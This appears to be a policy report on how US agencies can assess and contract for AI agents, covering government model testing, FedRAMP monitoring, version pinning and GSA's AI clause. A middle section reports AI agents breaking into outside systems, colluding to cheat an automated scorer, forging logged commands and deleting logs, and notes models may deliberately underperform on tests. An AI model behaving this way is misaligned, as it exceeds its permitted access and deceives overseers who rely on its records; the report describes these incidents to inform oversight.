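The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, was already testing frontier models before the June order. Anthropic and OpenAI have given CAISI models to test before release since 2024, and many other leading developers now do the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports this voluntary approach. The think tank CSIS described the June order as largely an expansion of this practice to more federal agencies.

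CAISI's agreements focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). CAISI's tests could therefore be more relevant to some declared safety levels than the NSA's cyber benchmark is. For example, a CAISI biology test might support or contradict Anthropic's judgment that a model falls below CB-2.

A buyer may never find out which. The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI didn't provide for public transparency about the tests and evaluations. A developer can mention CAISI's work in its system card, but the buyer then reads the developer's account of what the government found.

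The UK's AI Security Institute publishes more of its work, including its tests of how well GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra can hack and its tests of cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models. An American contracting officer can therefore learn more about the two Astra models' hacking skills from the British government than from the NSA's classified benchmark.

Publication also lets readers judge the tests. The institute disclosed that the set-up of its July cheating tests was faulty. If a classified test had a similar fault, nobody outside the government would discover it. However, the institute tested the models on hacking tasks, and an agent that cheats when it can't break into a server might behave differently when it can't open a medical record.

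### What a civilian contracting officer can see

Suppose a contracting officer at a benefits agency is choosing an agent to process claims. Assessors and governments may have examined the underlying model in several ways:

| Check | Main subject | What the officer can read |
|---|---|---|
| Outside test before release | A model's capabilities or behaviour | A summary in the system card, and sometimes the tester's own report |
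| Embedded assessment | The developer's internal use of AI | Whatever the assessor may publish |
| Compliance audit | Whether the developer follows its rules or the law | Ask the developer |
| CAISI test | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Possibly a mention in the system card |
| NSA benchmark | Advanced cyber capabilities | Nothing, unless the government decides to share it |
| UK AI Security Institute test | Varies, including hacking and cheating | The institute's published reports |

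The June order lets officials share the benchmark assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but it doesn't mention contracting officers. A separate part of the order directs officials to help agencies and critical infrastructure operators get cyber-defence tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. An agency could therefore receive a covered model without seeing the assessment that led to its designation.

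A vendor might informally tell a procurement officer how its model did on a secret test. The officer would have no way to verify the result, and could hardly tell a losing bidder that the contract had been awarded on that basis.

A model becomes covered because it is good at cyber operations, so a high score on the NSA's benchmark is a reason for caution rather than evidence of safety. A model that isn't covered might lack those skills, but its developer might also have declined to take part, or the government might not have reviewed it yet. It could also be an open model, which the August framework leaves out. A vendor could truthfully say that the government had not designated its model, and a buyer might mistake this for approval.

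If a small integrator builds its claims assistant on an open model, the federal review may never have examined the model, and it certainly didn't test the assistant's tools and permissions. Companies with less advanced closed models also seem likely to fall outside the framework, according to Axios' August report. Agencies may well buy these products for routine work because they are cheap.

Even if the officer could read the full benchmark results, they would learn little about a model's safety in most benefits work, because a model's skill at breaking into a network is different from its resistance to instructions hidden in a claimant's letter. The order was never meant to cover such work. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) observed in June that the order focused on cybersecurity and national security, with little on AI safety more broadly.

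The results would be more useful to an agency that planned to let an AI agent run code on the agency's servers, since a designated model would need stricter isolation. But the agency can often reach the same conclusion from public evidence, such as OpenAI's Critical finding for GPT-6.2 Astra and the UK institute's tests.

### A proposal for independent government assessors

On 9 October 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, Mingyan Liu's proposal to change how the June order works. Liu's main objection is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu also objects that the order sets no criteria for who can become a trusted partner.

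The Defense Department would choose assessors from the federally funded research and development centres, which do research for the government under long-term agreements. Liu suggests four: a national security centre run by MITRE, the computing centre of the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These four already work on AI and cybersecurity with the agencies that run the benchmark. Federal officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners after consulting the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

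Unlike private assessors, the centres wouldn't depend on money from the developers whose models they tested, because their agreements with the government restrict outside work. But they would be less independent of the government. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them. A centre that relied on the department for most of its funding might be reluctant to announce that the NSA had made a mistake.

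Liu accepts that adding an assessor would take time and money, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. The existing contracts would save months of negotiation, but they wouldn't fund new work, and the June order came with no new money.

Delay could be harder to manage. The government gets a covered model for at most 30 days before the developer plans to share it with other partners. If an assessor used three weeks of that, the NSA would have little more than a week to read the findings and ask for further tests. The centre could work alongside the NSA from the first day, but then both would need access to a model the developer is trying to show to as few people as possible. More testing after release would help, because the 30-day limit applies only to early access.

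The centres might also struggle to find enough people. Any shortage would be smaller than CMMC's, because only a few companies make frontier models. But those companies release new versions every few weeks, and the people who can test them properly could earn far more at an AI company. Experience in ordinary cybersecurity may not be enough either, since a model can recognize a test or deliberately do badly on it.

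For a civilian buyer, the biggest objection to the plan is secrecy. Liu compares the plan to FedRAMP, but agencies can read the evidence in a FedRAMP package. If the new assessors gave their findings only to officials with clearances, the NSA might make better decisions while a benefits agency still learned nothing about the model it was buying.

The government could fix much of this by having the assessors write a short unclassified statement for each model. The statement could give the exact version, the date, the subjects of the tests and whether the safeguards were on, without revealing the questions or the threshold. CAISI could do the same for its own tests without waiting for Liu's plan. A contracting officer couldn't learn from the statement whether an agent can handle disability claims, but could at least see whether anyone outside the developer had tested the model on offer.

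## Keeping a safety finding valid after award

A test result applies to the version tested, with the tools and safeguards it had at the time. After the contract starts, the developer may replace the model, the integrator may add a tool, and agency staff may rewrite the agent's instructions. Government IT teams check systems after approval through a process called continuous monitoring. This process works well for finding unpatched software, but it was not designed to detect when an agent starts misreading medical letters.

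### What continuous monitoring covers

Most FedRAMP services have relied on monthly scans for known software flaws. In June 2026, after a new directive from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, FedRAMP (2026) announced that monthly scanning was no longer enough. Stricter rules apply to every certified service from 7 December.

Under FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026), providers must look for weaknesses through scans, penetration tests, bug bounties, supplier monitoring and other methods. Even an out-of-date description of a security control counts as a weakness. The recommended intervals depend on the certification class, from B (formerly Low) to D (formerly High):

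| Task | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a sample of similar machines | Every 7 days | Every 3 days | Daily |
| Check components likely to drift from their approved state | Monthly | Every 14 days | Every 7 days |
| Check everything else | Every 6 months | Monthly | Monthly |
| Reduce the risk from the most serious flaws that attackers can reach over the internet | Within 4 days | Within 2 days | Within 12 hours |

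FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to report to agencies at least monthly on the weaknesses they have found, how badly each could affect agencies, and when they expect to reduce the risk. FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026) adds a quarterly report summarizing recent and planned changes and any reportable incidents. Agencies must read each quarterly report and consider whether the changes affect the risk they accepted. Existing 20x services must follow the quarterly rules from January 2027 and Rev5 services from April, both with grace periods.

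Incidents have much shorter deadlines. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* gives a Class C provider one hour to send a first report on a serious incident, then requires updates every six hours. But an incident is reportable only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customers' data.

A provider that lacks proper procedures for reporting incidents gets three months to fix them and can then lose its certification. Providers that ignore the new vulnerability rules will lose theirs after 7 March 2027. FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers* also proposed that assessors treat gaps in monitoring as high-impact findings. These penalties are for poor security or poor reporting, not for how a model behaves.

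### Which changes a provider must announce

Providers used to give 30 days' notice before any significant change, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. FedRAMP (2026) explained in February that a lighter process would reduce the burden on agencies and give them the latest capabilities "without undue delay". Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), the notice depends on the kind of change:

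- Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice.
- Adaptive changes, which include most others, need notice within 10 business days after the provider finishes.
- Transformative changes, such as a new AI capability that affects federal data in a different way, need notice 30 business days before the provider starts, with an update 10 business days before and more notices afterwards.

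The provider decides which category applies. It must keep a record of its reasoning for FedRAMP, but doesn't have to include that record in the package agencies see.

One of FedRAMP's own examples of an adaptive change is adding models to an approved AI service, provided this does not expose federal data to new services. The rules do not mention safeguards, memory or system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything). The entries for those below are therefore inferences from FedRAMP's definitions:

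| Change | FedRAMP notice | New system card |
|---|---|---|
| New model added | Within 10 business days afterwards | Usually |
| Model replaced under the same name | The same, unless the provider treats it as routine | Sometimes |
| System prompt rewritten | Probably none | Unlikely |
| Safeguards loosened | Probably none, unless agency data becomes less secure | Sometimes a revision |
| New tool, such as access to email | In advance if it affects federal data in a new way, otherwise usually afterwards | Sometimes, if the tool is the developer's own |
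| Memory kept between sessions | Probably in advance, if it stores federal data in a new way | Unlikely |

In August 2026, OpenAI added the GPT-5.6 models to its government service, which closely matches FedRAMP's example of an adaptive change. The new notice rules were still optional for existing services then, but under them OpenAI could have waited two weeks after the change to tell agencies. An agent that handled 500 files a working day would have processed 5,000 in that time.

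The October update to GPT-6 Sol is a harder case because OpenAI replaced the model but kept the name, though it did publish a new system card. A provider making the same change in a government service could classify it as adaptive, because it swaps one component for a similar one, or as routine, because it is part of regular development. If the provider chose routine, agencies would not be notified and might miss the new card.

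Even when a notice arrives, it may not help the agency judge safety. The provider must describe the change, the reason for it, the effect on customers and the provider's business or security analysis, but it doesn't have to say whether the new model is more likely to obey hidden instructions. The agency also has to record when its own staff rewrite a prompt or widen the agent's permissions, because nobody outside the agency will send a notice of those changes.

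### How late OpenAI noticed its own agents

The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 shows how a developer with plenty of monitoring can still miss what its agents are doing. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board, along with forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged network scanning; staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the test continue |
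| 5 July | After a software server failed, staff found signs that someone had taken control of it |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity inside the company |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion and told Hugging Face |

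OpenAI linked its agent to the break-in nine days after it began and four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Earlier, on 17 July, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), people familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI noticed its agent's activity only after the FBI had been notified.

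The monitoring tools raised alarms and staff investigated them, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize in early July how significant the communication between agents was. An agency could make the same mistake if it has not decided in advance which alerts should stop an agent and who has the authority to stop it.

OpenAI emphasizes that these were test conditions. The agents ran without its usual cyber safeguards, and the model that did most of the damage was a research prototype it never intended to release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part. OpenAI says the safeguards in its commercial products would have detected the attack. That may be right, and an agency shouldn't assume that its claims assistant will hack another company. But if OpenAI is right, the agency's protection depends on safeguards that can change without notice.

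The incident also shows how narrowly FedRAMP defines a reportable incident. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data. If that is correct, the intrusion wasn't reportable, and a quarterly report could correctly certify that no reportable incident had occurred. An agency considering GPT-5.6 in August would have had to learn about the intrusion from the news or from OpenAI's publications.

In another incident, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki and used it to swap tips on cheating in the company's tests. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI did not say when it learned of this, and that the company argued the industry has no standard for disclosing such behaviour.

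Government systems could be exposed in similar ways. Former officials and security experts told Nextgov (*Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face*, 2026) that old systems, contractors and agencies' own use of AI could all give AI agents a way in. Their warning is not evidence that OpenAI's agents attacked a government website. OpenAI says its agents also used other outside systems, including an account on an unnamed company's service, a customer's application hosted by the cloud company Modal, and public services for taking screenshots and sharing text.

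### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were trying to find out how an automated scorer worked so they could cheat on a test. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed.

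The investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth, and obtained about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But they could not run the main model or look through OpenAI's infrastructure data themselves, and had to request the data they wanted.

OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. According to Redwood Research's copy of the report, the inquiry also did not cover how well the safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, or the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes. The evidence for when OpenAI detected the problem therefore comes mainly from the company itself.

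The three investigators could not read all the material, so they gave much of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made mistakes and may have described other agents' conduct too charitably. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 in free computing credits. OpenAI could remove non-public information, and the investigators say they noted every removal that mattered to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

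The inquiry gives an agency good evidence of how AI agents can behave when they face impossible tasks and can communicate with one another, but it can't show whether OpenAI would catch the next incident sooner.

### Watching what an agent does

An agency needs its own record of a claims agent's work because it can't rely on the provider to notice that the agent is making more mistakes. The record begins with a log of what the agent read, which tools it used, what it changed, and which versions of the model and system prompt were running. Without the versions, an investigator might find 40 wrong corrections but be unable to tell whether they began with an update.

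The agent should not be able to edit this log. In the OpenAI incident, agents learned to make a record show one command while they ran another. Wijk and colleagues found successful examples in about 7% of the records they examined, though all were small tests. Some agents also tried to delete logs inside their own workspaces. A benefits agency should therefore have the case-file system itself record each change, and the agency should compare that record with the agent's account.

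Staff should also look at how the agent uses its permissions. If it has had access to payment records for three months and never needed them, the agency can remove that access. Repeated attempts to open forbidden files deserve attention even if every attempt fails. The cause might be a badly written prompt, a document containing malicious instructions, or an agent trying to get around an obstacle.

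Neither kind of record shows whether the agent read a letter correctly, so people have to check a sample of its work. Part of the sample should be random, because checking only cases that look suspicious will miss the errors that look normal. Reviewers should read the claimant's document before they see the agent's answer, or they may adopt its mistake.

The agency should track how often caseworkers overrule the agent. If overrides fall from 8% to 2%, the agent may have improved, or staff may have stopped checking. The agency can find out which by comparing the override rate with the errors in the random sample and with decisions later overturned on appeal. It can also put a few cases with known errors into a practice queue and see whether caseworkers catch them.

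Finally, the agency needs a fixed set of tasks to repeat after every change. For a claims agent, these might include ordinary letters, illegible scans, files it can't open, and documents with hidden instructions. M-25-22 already calls for independent evaluations with data the vendor can't see. The agency should keep most of the set unchanged so it can compare results over time, and add tasks as staff discover new kinds of failure.

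### How many test runs are enough

Suppose a claims agent mishandles 1% of test letters, and the agency wants to know whether a new version has raised this to 3%. That increase would mean about 200 more mistakes per 10,000 letters.

In 100 runs, the agency would expect one failure at the old rate and three at the new one. This difference is too small to be reliable evidence of a change, because an agent whose true rate is still 1% will fail three or more times in about 8% of such tests. In 300 runs, the expected numbers are three and nine, which are easier to tell apart.

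The agency can calculate how well a test would work before running it. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of exactly *k* failures in *n* runs is:

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which *k* runs fail. Adding up the chances for every number of failures at or above an alarm point gives the probability of an alarm:

| Runs | Failures that trigger an alarm | False alarm if the rate is still 1% | Alarm if the rate is now 3% |
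|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 or more | 2% | 35% |
| 300 | 7 or more | 3% | 80% |
| 400 | 8 or more | 5% | 91% |

About 300 runs is a reasonable minimum. With 100 runs and an alarm set at four failures, an agency would miss the deterioration about two times in three. The agency also has to decide exactly what counts as a failure before testing, or staff might be tempted to excuse the one that would trigger the alarm.

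These figures assume the agency already knows the old rate is 1%. If it has to measure both versions, it needs about 600 runs of each to have the same 80% chance of detecting the rise, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The runs also need to be reasonably independent, because thirty attempts at each of ten letters would mostly show how the agent handles those ten letters.

If the agency repeats the 300-run test every month, it has about a one-in-three chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing changes. It should respond to most alarms by limiting what the agent can do and repeating the test, not by cancelling the contract. Chance also affects the samples that people review, so an agency that checks 20 files a month can't tell whether the error rate is 1% or 3%.

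### When to suspend, retest or reauthorize

Charnock and colleagues recommend targeted investigations of developers after serious incidents or material changes. An agency can do much the same with its own agents on a smaller scale.

The agency should suspend an agent that gets around its permissions, tampers with records or sends information to the wrong person. One confirmed case is enough, whatever the average failure rate. It should also suspend an agent that can make changes if staff can't confirm which model is running, or if the developer discloses a serious fault that could affect the agency's version. Suspension can be partial. The agency could stop the agent from editing files but still let it summarize them, unless the fault involves leaked data or misleading summaries.

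A retest makes sense after any change to the model, system prompt, safeguards, tools or memory, and when the error rate in reviewed samples rises. The agency should also repeat the test every quarter, because it may not hear about every change. After a small prompt edit, it may need to rerun only the relevant tasks, but a new model should get the full set.

The authorizing official needs to make a new decision when the agent creates a risk that the original approval didn't cover, for example by gaining permission to issue payments, access to medical records, or memory that carries information from one claimant's case into another. A new model that passes the tests and keeps the same permissions may need only a note in the file. If the model fails, or if its system card reports a much greater ability to break out of restricted environments, the official should reconsider the approval even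 though the agent's job is the same.

### The case against pinning a version

To keep a safety finding valid, the agency needs some control over when the model changes. Version pinning provides this by keeping the agency on a particular version until it chooses to move. One objection is that the agency then gives up better performance and security fixes. FedRAMP changed its notice rules partly to avoid delaying such updates.

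Staying on an old model for years has serious drawbacks. Attackers have more time to find ways around its safeguards, and the developer may stop supporting it. A newer model might also make fewer mistakes with claimants' letters, in which case delaying the upgrade harms the people the agency is trying to protect.

An agency can pin the model and still accept patches to the servers, login system and other software around it. Newer models aren't always safer. Both GPT-6.2 models, for example, were less resistant to jailbreaks than their predecessors. An agency that updates automatically gets the regressions along with the improvements, and may not find out which changes matter for its work until claimants complain.

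Pinning the agent to its old version for only a short time avoids most of the drawbacks. The agency might take 30 days to run the fixed tasks on the new version and have that version process copies of real cases without changing any records. If the new version does better, the agency can switch early. If the developer finds a dangerous flaw in the old version, the agency should switch at once or withdraw the agent's editing rights until the replacement has been tested.

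Automatic updates are probably fine for a chatbot that drafts press releases, because an employee reads every draft. The case for pinning the model version is much stronger for an agent that edits benefit files. If the provider won't offer pinning, the agency can make the agent read-only whenever the model changes and restore its editing rights after the new version passes the tests.

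## Turning a declaration into a contract obligation

If a developer's published safety claims turn out to be wrong, an agency's right to a correction, a refund or an explanation comes from its contract. Most of what a developer publishes about a model is never written into a contract, so an agency can retest its AI agent after every update and still have none of these rights.

### Why a published statement may bind nobody

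Suppose a benefits agency is considering a claims assistant that an integrator built on a Claude model. An official reads Anthropic's system card, likes the results on resistance to hidden instructions, and recommends the purchase. Six months after the agency buys it, the assistant follows an instruction hidden in a claimant's letter. The agency's contract is with the integrator, which never promised anything about hidden instructions. Anthropic published the test results, but it has no contract with the agency.

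Buying directly from the developer solves only part of the problem. Contracts often state that the written document is the whole agreement, which tends to exclude claims the seller made elsewhere. Software companies' standard terms also usually disclaim most warranties. A court might treat a specific factual claim as part of the bargain, but probably not a judgment such as "below CB-2".

A safety claim can enter a contract in several forms, which give the agency very different rights:

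| Form | Example | If something goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Description | "The assistant runs on a model below CB-2" | The agency may have no remedy |
| Warranty | "The delivered version obeys hidden instructions in at most 1% of the attached tests" | The agency can demand a fix or compensation |
| Duty to notify | "The contractor will report any change in the declared level within two business days" | The contractor is in breach if it stays silent, but not because the level changed |
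| Right to test | "The agency may run its own test letters through the live system" | The agency finds out, but needs another term to act on the result |

A warranty works best for facts that both sides can check. Few sellers would guarantee that nobody will misuse a model, and one that did would probably charge a lot for it. A duty to notify costs much less, because the contractor promises only to pass on what it knows. A contractor that gets paid on a warranty it knows is false risks a suit under the False Claims Act.

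### How GSA drafted its AI clause

GSA's standard contract language on AI is clause 552.239-7001 of its acquisition regulation. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March. It would have gone into every GSA solicitation and contract for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities". GSA planned to add it in a routine update to its schedule of approved vendors. JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* notes that this gave vendors only until 20 March to comment. GSA later extended the deadline.

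Two of the March terms were directly relevant to safety. One gave the government a licence to use AI systems for "any lawful Government purpose". The other barred a system from refusing a request on the basis of the vendor's own policies. Ward & Berry's *Navigating the GSA’s Proposed AI Procurement Clause* explains that vendors would have found the second hard to obey because a model's safety mechanisms are difficult to separate from the model itself. A company can switch off an outside filter fairly easily, but it may have to retrain a model that was trained to refuse requests. The retrained model would then need its own safety tests.

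GSA dropped both terms in its second draft, published on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists several other concessions, including protection for trade secrets and a chance to fix problems before GSA terminated a contract for cause. The new draft covered only large language models and the government data they handle. According to Holland & Knight (2026), it had separate sets of terms for developers, system operators, integrators and service providers, and the main contractor had to pass the right set to each company, a practice contract lawyers call "flow-down".

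GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) objected that most contractors are integrators or users of AI and can answer only for what they control. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, called flow-down unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Such a developer may have no contract with the integrator that could include the clause. ACT (2026), another trade group, wanted GSA to replace absolute wording on "material change" and to tie the clause to the amount and sensitivity of the data involved.

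These objections are much stronger against guarantees about the model than against duties to pass on information. An integrator can't truthfully guarantee how a developer trained a model, and a small integrator might leave the market if required to give such a guarantee. But an integrator can say which model it uses, forward the developer's notices and test its own product.

*GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) describes a government right to run unannounced tests with undisclosed benchmarks. This gave contractors another reason to worry, because they could fail a test they had never seen and have trouble disputing the result. But the secrecy helps buyers because developers can't train for the test.

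Civil liberties groups had a different concern about the March draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and its co-signatories (EFF, 2026) said the administration was using procurement to influence AI companies' development decisions. They cited the requirement that models follow "unbiased AI principles" and the president's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products.

GSA announced the final version on 28 September. It changed several of the disputed terms, as Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports:

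| Term | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Which suppliers have duties | Those in four roles, including developer | Those that handle government data |
| Vetting of suppliers | "Due diligence" | "Best efforts" |
| Suspending the model | Until the contractor fixes performance problems | At any time |
| Neutrality | "Unbiased AI principles" | Mostly "reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |

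Nvidia had argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", and GSA largely agreed. This rule is sensible for privacy, since a company that never sees an agency's files can't leak them, but it is a poor rule for safety claims. If an integrator uses a model through a cloud platform that keeps all customer data away from the developer, the developer falls outside the clause's definition of a subcontractor, even though it ran the safety tests and wrote the system card.

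### What the final clause requires

The clause took effect on 19 October as a class deviation, which GSA can use before it completes formal rulemaking. Contracting officers can also add it to existing contracts. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause applies when the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature and the model receives or produces government data. Such products include chatbots, agents and document tools. The clause does not apply to a contractor's purely internal use of AI.

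Most of the duties concern data. Hosting, support and security companies may see government data "only to the extent necessary" to perform the contract. The clause also covers records that reveal how the government works, such as prompts that could let someone infer what kind of fraud an office was investigating. When the contract ends, the vendor must delete the data and anything derived from it, including copies of a model that the vendor trained further on agency files.

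A contractor must report a material violation of the clause to the contracting officer within 72 hours. An example would be support staff reading case files they had no need to see. A newly discovered danger in the model would not qualify unless it also involved a breach of the contractor's duties.

The clause overrides conflicting vendor policies and click-through terms. For example, a developer may not keep prompts for a purpose the clause forbids, even if its standard terms allow it. But a vendor's limits on how customers may use its model may not conflict with the clause, because GSA removed the lawful-purpose licence and the ban on refusals in June.

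The most useful safety term requires the contractor to notify the government within seven calendar days of identifying a material change that weakens guardrails, increases bias or makes the model less accurate. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), a commentary for private buyers, the notice must also describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. Zava also notes that the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so the agency may learn of it well after it takes effect.

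Before replacing a model, the contractor must use "reasonable efforts" to give the agency access to the old and new versions together for at least 30 days if the new version is major, or 15 if it is minor. If another company controls the old model's retirement, the contractor need only tell the agency within five business days of learning of it and do its best to provide early access to the successor. Developers often give more time than this. On 30 September, for example, Anthropic gave 61 days' notice that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4.5. That notice would have benefited an integrator's customer only if the integrator spent those days helping the customer test the replacement.

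The government may also run automated tests of the system, in the form its employees use, for safety, truthfulness and other qualities. For agents, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded steps, sources and human reviewers, if the system performs and records them. An official investigating a wrong benefit payment could use the summary to find the letter the agent had read. The clause describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning".

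None of the duties described by Will, Zava or Wiley's lawyers is a duty to supply a system card or state a declared safety level:

| Safety information | Position under the clause |
|---|---|
| System card | No duty; agencies request cards separately under M-26-04 |
| Declared safety level | No duty |
| Safety test results | Limited: evaluation details after a harmful change, and testing methods tied to neutrality on request |
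| Notice of a changed level | Only if the same change also weakens guardrails or makes the output worse |
| The agency's own safety tests | Allowed |

The clause would not require a contractor to notify anyone if Anthropic decided that a model had crossed CB-2 and strengthened its filters in response, because the declared level would have risen but the guardrails would not have weakened. It also would not require notice if a developer reworded a threshold, as Anthropic did with CB-2 in May. If the clause had been in force in August, it probably would have required notice when Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filters.

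For most benefits work, a notice about weaker guardrails is more useful than one about a new weapons tier. But an agency that lets an AI agent run code on its servers would want to know if OpenAI raised a model's cybersecurity rating from High to Critical.

Reactions to the final text were mostly favourable. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, welcomes the near-disappearance of the "unbiased AI principles". Corynne McSherry of EFF finds the phrase "unsolicited ideological content" unclear and still objects to the government's right to test for it. A vague test can hurt safety as well as speech, because an agency could suspend a sound model over its political output while never running the tests on hidden instructions.

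### Anthropic, the Pentagon and negotiated safeguards

The March draft appeared a week after the government broke publicly with Anthropic over who decides how an agency may use a model. The Defense Department wanted Claude available for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts the department's ultimatum and the president's late-February order that agencies stop using the company's products. The department also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

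Anthropic sued in March. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures later that month, but in April an appeals court in Washington let a separate designation stand while it considered the case. The legal fight was still going on in late October, when GSA announced a new discount deal for Claude. Wilkinson (2026) observes in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the company's relations with other parts of the government seem solid.

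The Pentagon and Anthropic both had serious arguments. The Pentagon's was that elected officials and the law should decide what the military may do, and that a commander can't plan around a supplier that might object halfway through an operation. Anthropic's was that a company doesn't have to sell a product for a job it believes the product can't do safely, and that the department could have bought from someone else. Neither argument justifies taking Claude away from a benefits office whose work doesn't involve weapons. Civilian agencies should plan for such interruptions, because a vendor's dispute with another department can end their access even if the product works well.

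A usage limit in a contract is also different from a safeguard in the software. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. It accepted use for all lawful purposes but said it would keep control of its safety systems. An agency with such a contract is allowed to make any lawful request, but the model may still refuse some.

Which of a developer's safety claims still hold depends on what the buyer negotiates away. Anthropic's CB-2 finding doesn't depend on its ban on domestic surveillance, so the finding would still hold if the ban were deleted. If the biology filters were removed, the capability finding would still hold, but the developer's claim that its safeguards are adequate would no longer apply to this customer's version. Its claim about the remaining risk would need a new argument, perhaps based on who has access and how the agency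 supervises them.

A public health laboratory, for example, may have good reason to remove a filter if the public version blocks answers it needs. Its contract should name the safeguard the developer is removing, state which parts of the system card no longer apply, and require new tests before anyone uses the changed version. Otherwise an official could keep relying on a card that describes protections the agency paid to remove. On a shared contract, the other agencies also need to know about the change.

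A contract's data terms can unintentionally weaken a safeguard. Some developers keep and review conversations to detect misuse. If an agency forbids this to protect its files, the monitoring described in the developer's system card may not cover the agency's accounts. The agency may be right to put privacy first, but it then has to watch for misuse itself.

### Laws that make safety statements enforceable

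Developers' safety statements can have legal force even when no contract mentions them. Three laws matter most to a buyer:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | European Commission |
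| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer could therefore face a penalty for knowingly publishing a false finding about weapons, but probably not for making an honest mistake.

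SB 53 gives a buyer little direct help. Only the attorney general can seek the penalty, and the money goes to the state. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An assistant that miscalculates disability payments falls far below that threshold. A $1 million fine is also only 0.2 percent of revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year, and a smaller share for the largest developers.

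The amended RAISE Act closely follows the California law but requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so an agency shouldn't assume that either law will survive unchanged. Safety commitments written into the agency's own contract wouldn't depend on either law.

The EU's penalties are much larger. A company with €20 billion in worldwide turnover could owe €600 million. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and its voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model, so the office sees evidence that the public may see only in summary.

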